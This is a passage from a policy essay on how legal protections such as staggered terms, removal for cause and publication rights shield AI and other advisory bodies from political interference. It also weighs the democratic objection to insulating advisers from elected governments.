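The review still gives governments some leverage. It could begin 17 months before the members' terms end and a few months after the Panel presents its first full report in May 2027. Members who want the Panel to survive therefore have a reason to avoid offending large groups of countries in that report. If an independent evaluation were published before the review, the Panel's supporters could defend it with evidence other than how agreeable it had been.

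For an AI body, the best sunset clause is probably a review every four or five years, held away from elections, after which the body continues unless the legislature votes to end it. A useless body could then survive through inertia, but because these bodies cost so little, that is a smaller risk than losing a useful one because nobody renewed it.

### What each protection has stopped

Most of the cases in the table come from outside AI, because few AI bodies have had any legal protection to test.

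| Protection | What it stopped or slowed | What it failed to stop | AI bodies that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own statute | Abolition of Australia's Climate Change Authority | David Nutt's dismissal; the silence of the National AI Advisory Committee | EU Scientific Panel |
| Staggered terms | A new majority on the US vaccine committee, for five months | Removal of all 17 members | None of the main ones |
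| Removal for cause | Dismissal of Federal Reserve governors at will | Dismissal of two Federal Trade commissioners | EU Scientific Panel |
| Several appointers, or a second body's consent | Removal of Voice of America's director | Indefinite leave for about 1,300 of its staff | UN Panel |
| Right or duty to publish | Suppression of the 2018 US climate assessment | Dismissal of the next assessment's authors | UN Panel; EU Scientific Panel, with exceptions for secrets |
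| Access to courts | The EPA's ban on grant-holders; votes by Kennedy's appointees | 27 months of the ban; the loss of a working vaccine committee | EU Scientific Panel, probably |

The protections work better together. A minister who can dismiss members mid-term can get around staggered terms, and a rule against dismissal gives little protection if all the terms end in the same month. A statute keeps the body in existence but often doesn't protect its members from removal. Courts also need a rule to enforce. In the vaccine case, no rule limited the dismissals themselves, so the balance requirement was the nearest one available.

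The protections that held best depended on someone outside the minister's control. In Australia, this was a Senate that the government did not control, and at Voice of America, a board whose approval officials could not get. By that standard, the UN Panel is better protected than its thin legal text suggests. The EU panel has a long legal text but is less protected than that text suggests, because the Commission appoints, judges, replaces and reappoints its members.

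### The democratic objection

If voters elect a president who promises lighter regulation of AI, it seems wrong for advisers chosen by his opponent to stay for years and contradict him in the government's name. Roberts made the general case in *Slaughter*. He wrote that subordinates can remain accountable to the President, "and the President to the people", only if the President can remove them, as quoted in The Federalist's *In Landmark Ruling, Supreme Court Affirms That Presidents Run The Executive Branch* (2026). Robert Malone, the vice chair of Kennedy's vaccine committee, made a similar complaint about the judge who suspended the committee.

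The objection has force against bodies that exercise power but much less against bodies that only advise, because an elected government can read the advice and do the opposite. Voters lose nothing when an adviser publicly disagrees with a minister, and knowing what the minister was told may help them judge his decision. Elected legislators also pass the laws that protect advisers, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued about commissions in her dissent. She wrote that the ruling gave the President a power "unknown even to the English Crown", according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026).

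The more an advisory body's advice binds other people, the more say elected politicians should have over who sits on it. The vaccine committee's votes decide what insurers must pay for, so Kennedy had a stronger claim to influence its membership than Johnson had to silence Nutt. An alert from the EU Scientific Panel falls between the committee's votes and Nutt's advice, because the AI Office must respond to it but need not act.

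A new government can have a say in an advisory body without being free to dismiss members mid-term. Under staggered terms, it fills some seats each year. It could also set some of the body's questions and answer its advice in writing. If it wants to remove a member early, it should have to publish its grounds and let a court or another independent body check them.

A harder problem is that such rules protect whoever holds the seats. If Congress had limited dismissals from the vaccine committee in 2024, the 17 members would probably have served out their terms. If it did so in 2027, the next health secretary might have to wait years to replace the people Kennedy is about to choose. Congress would need to fix the appointment process before making members hard to remove.
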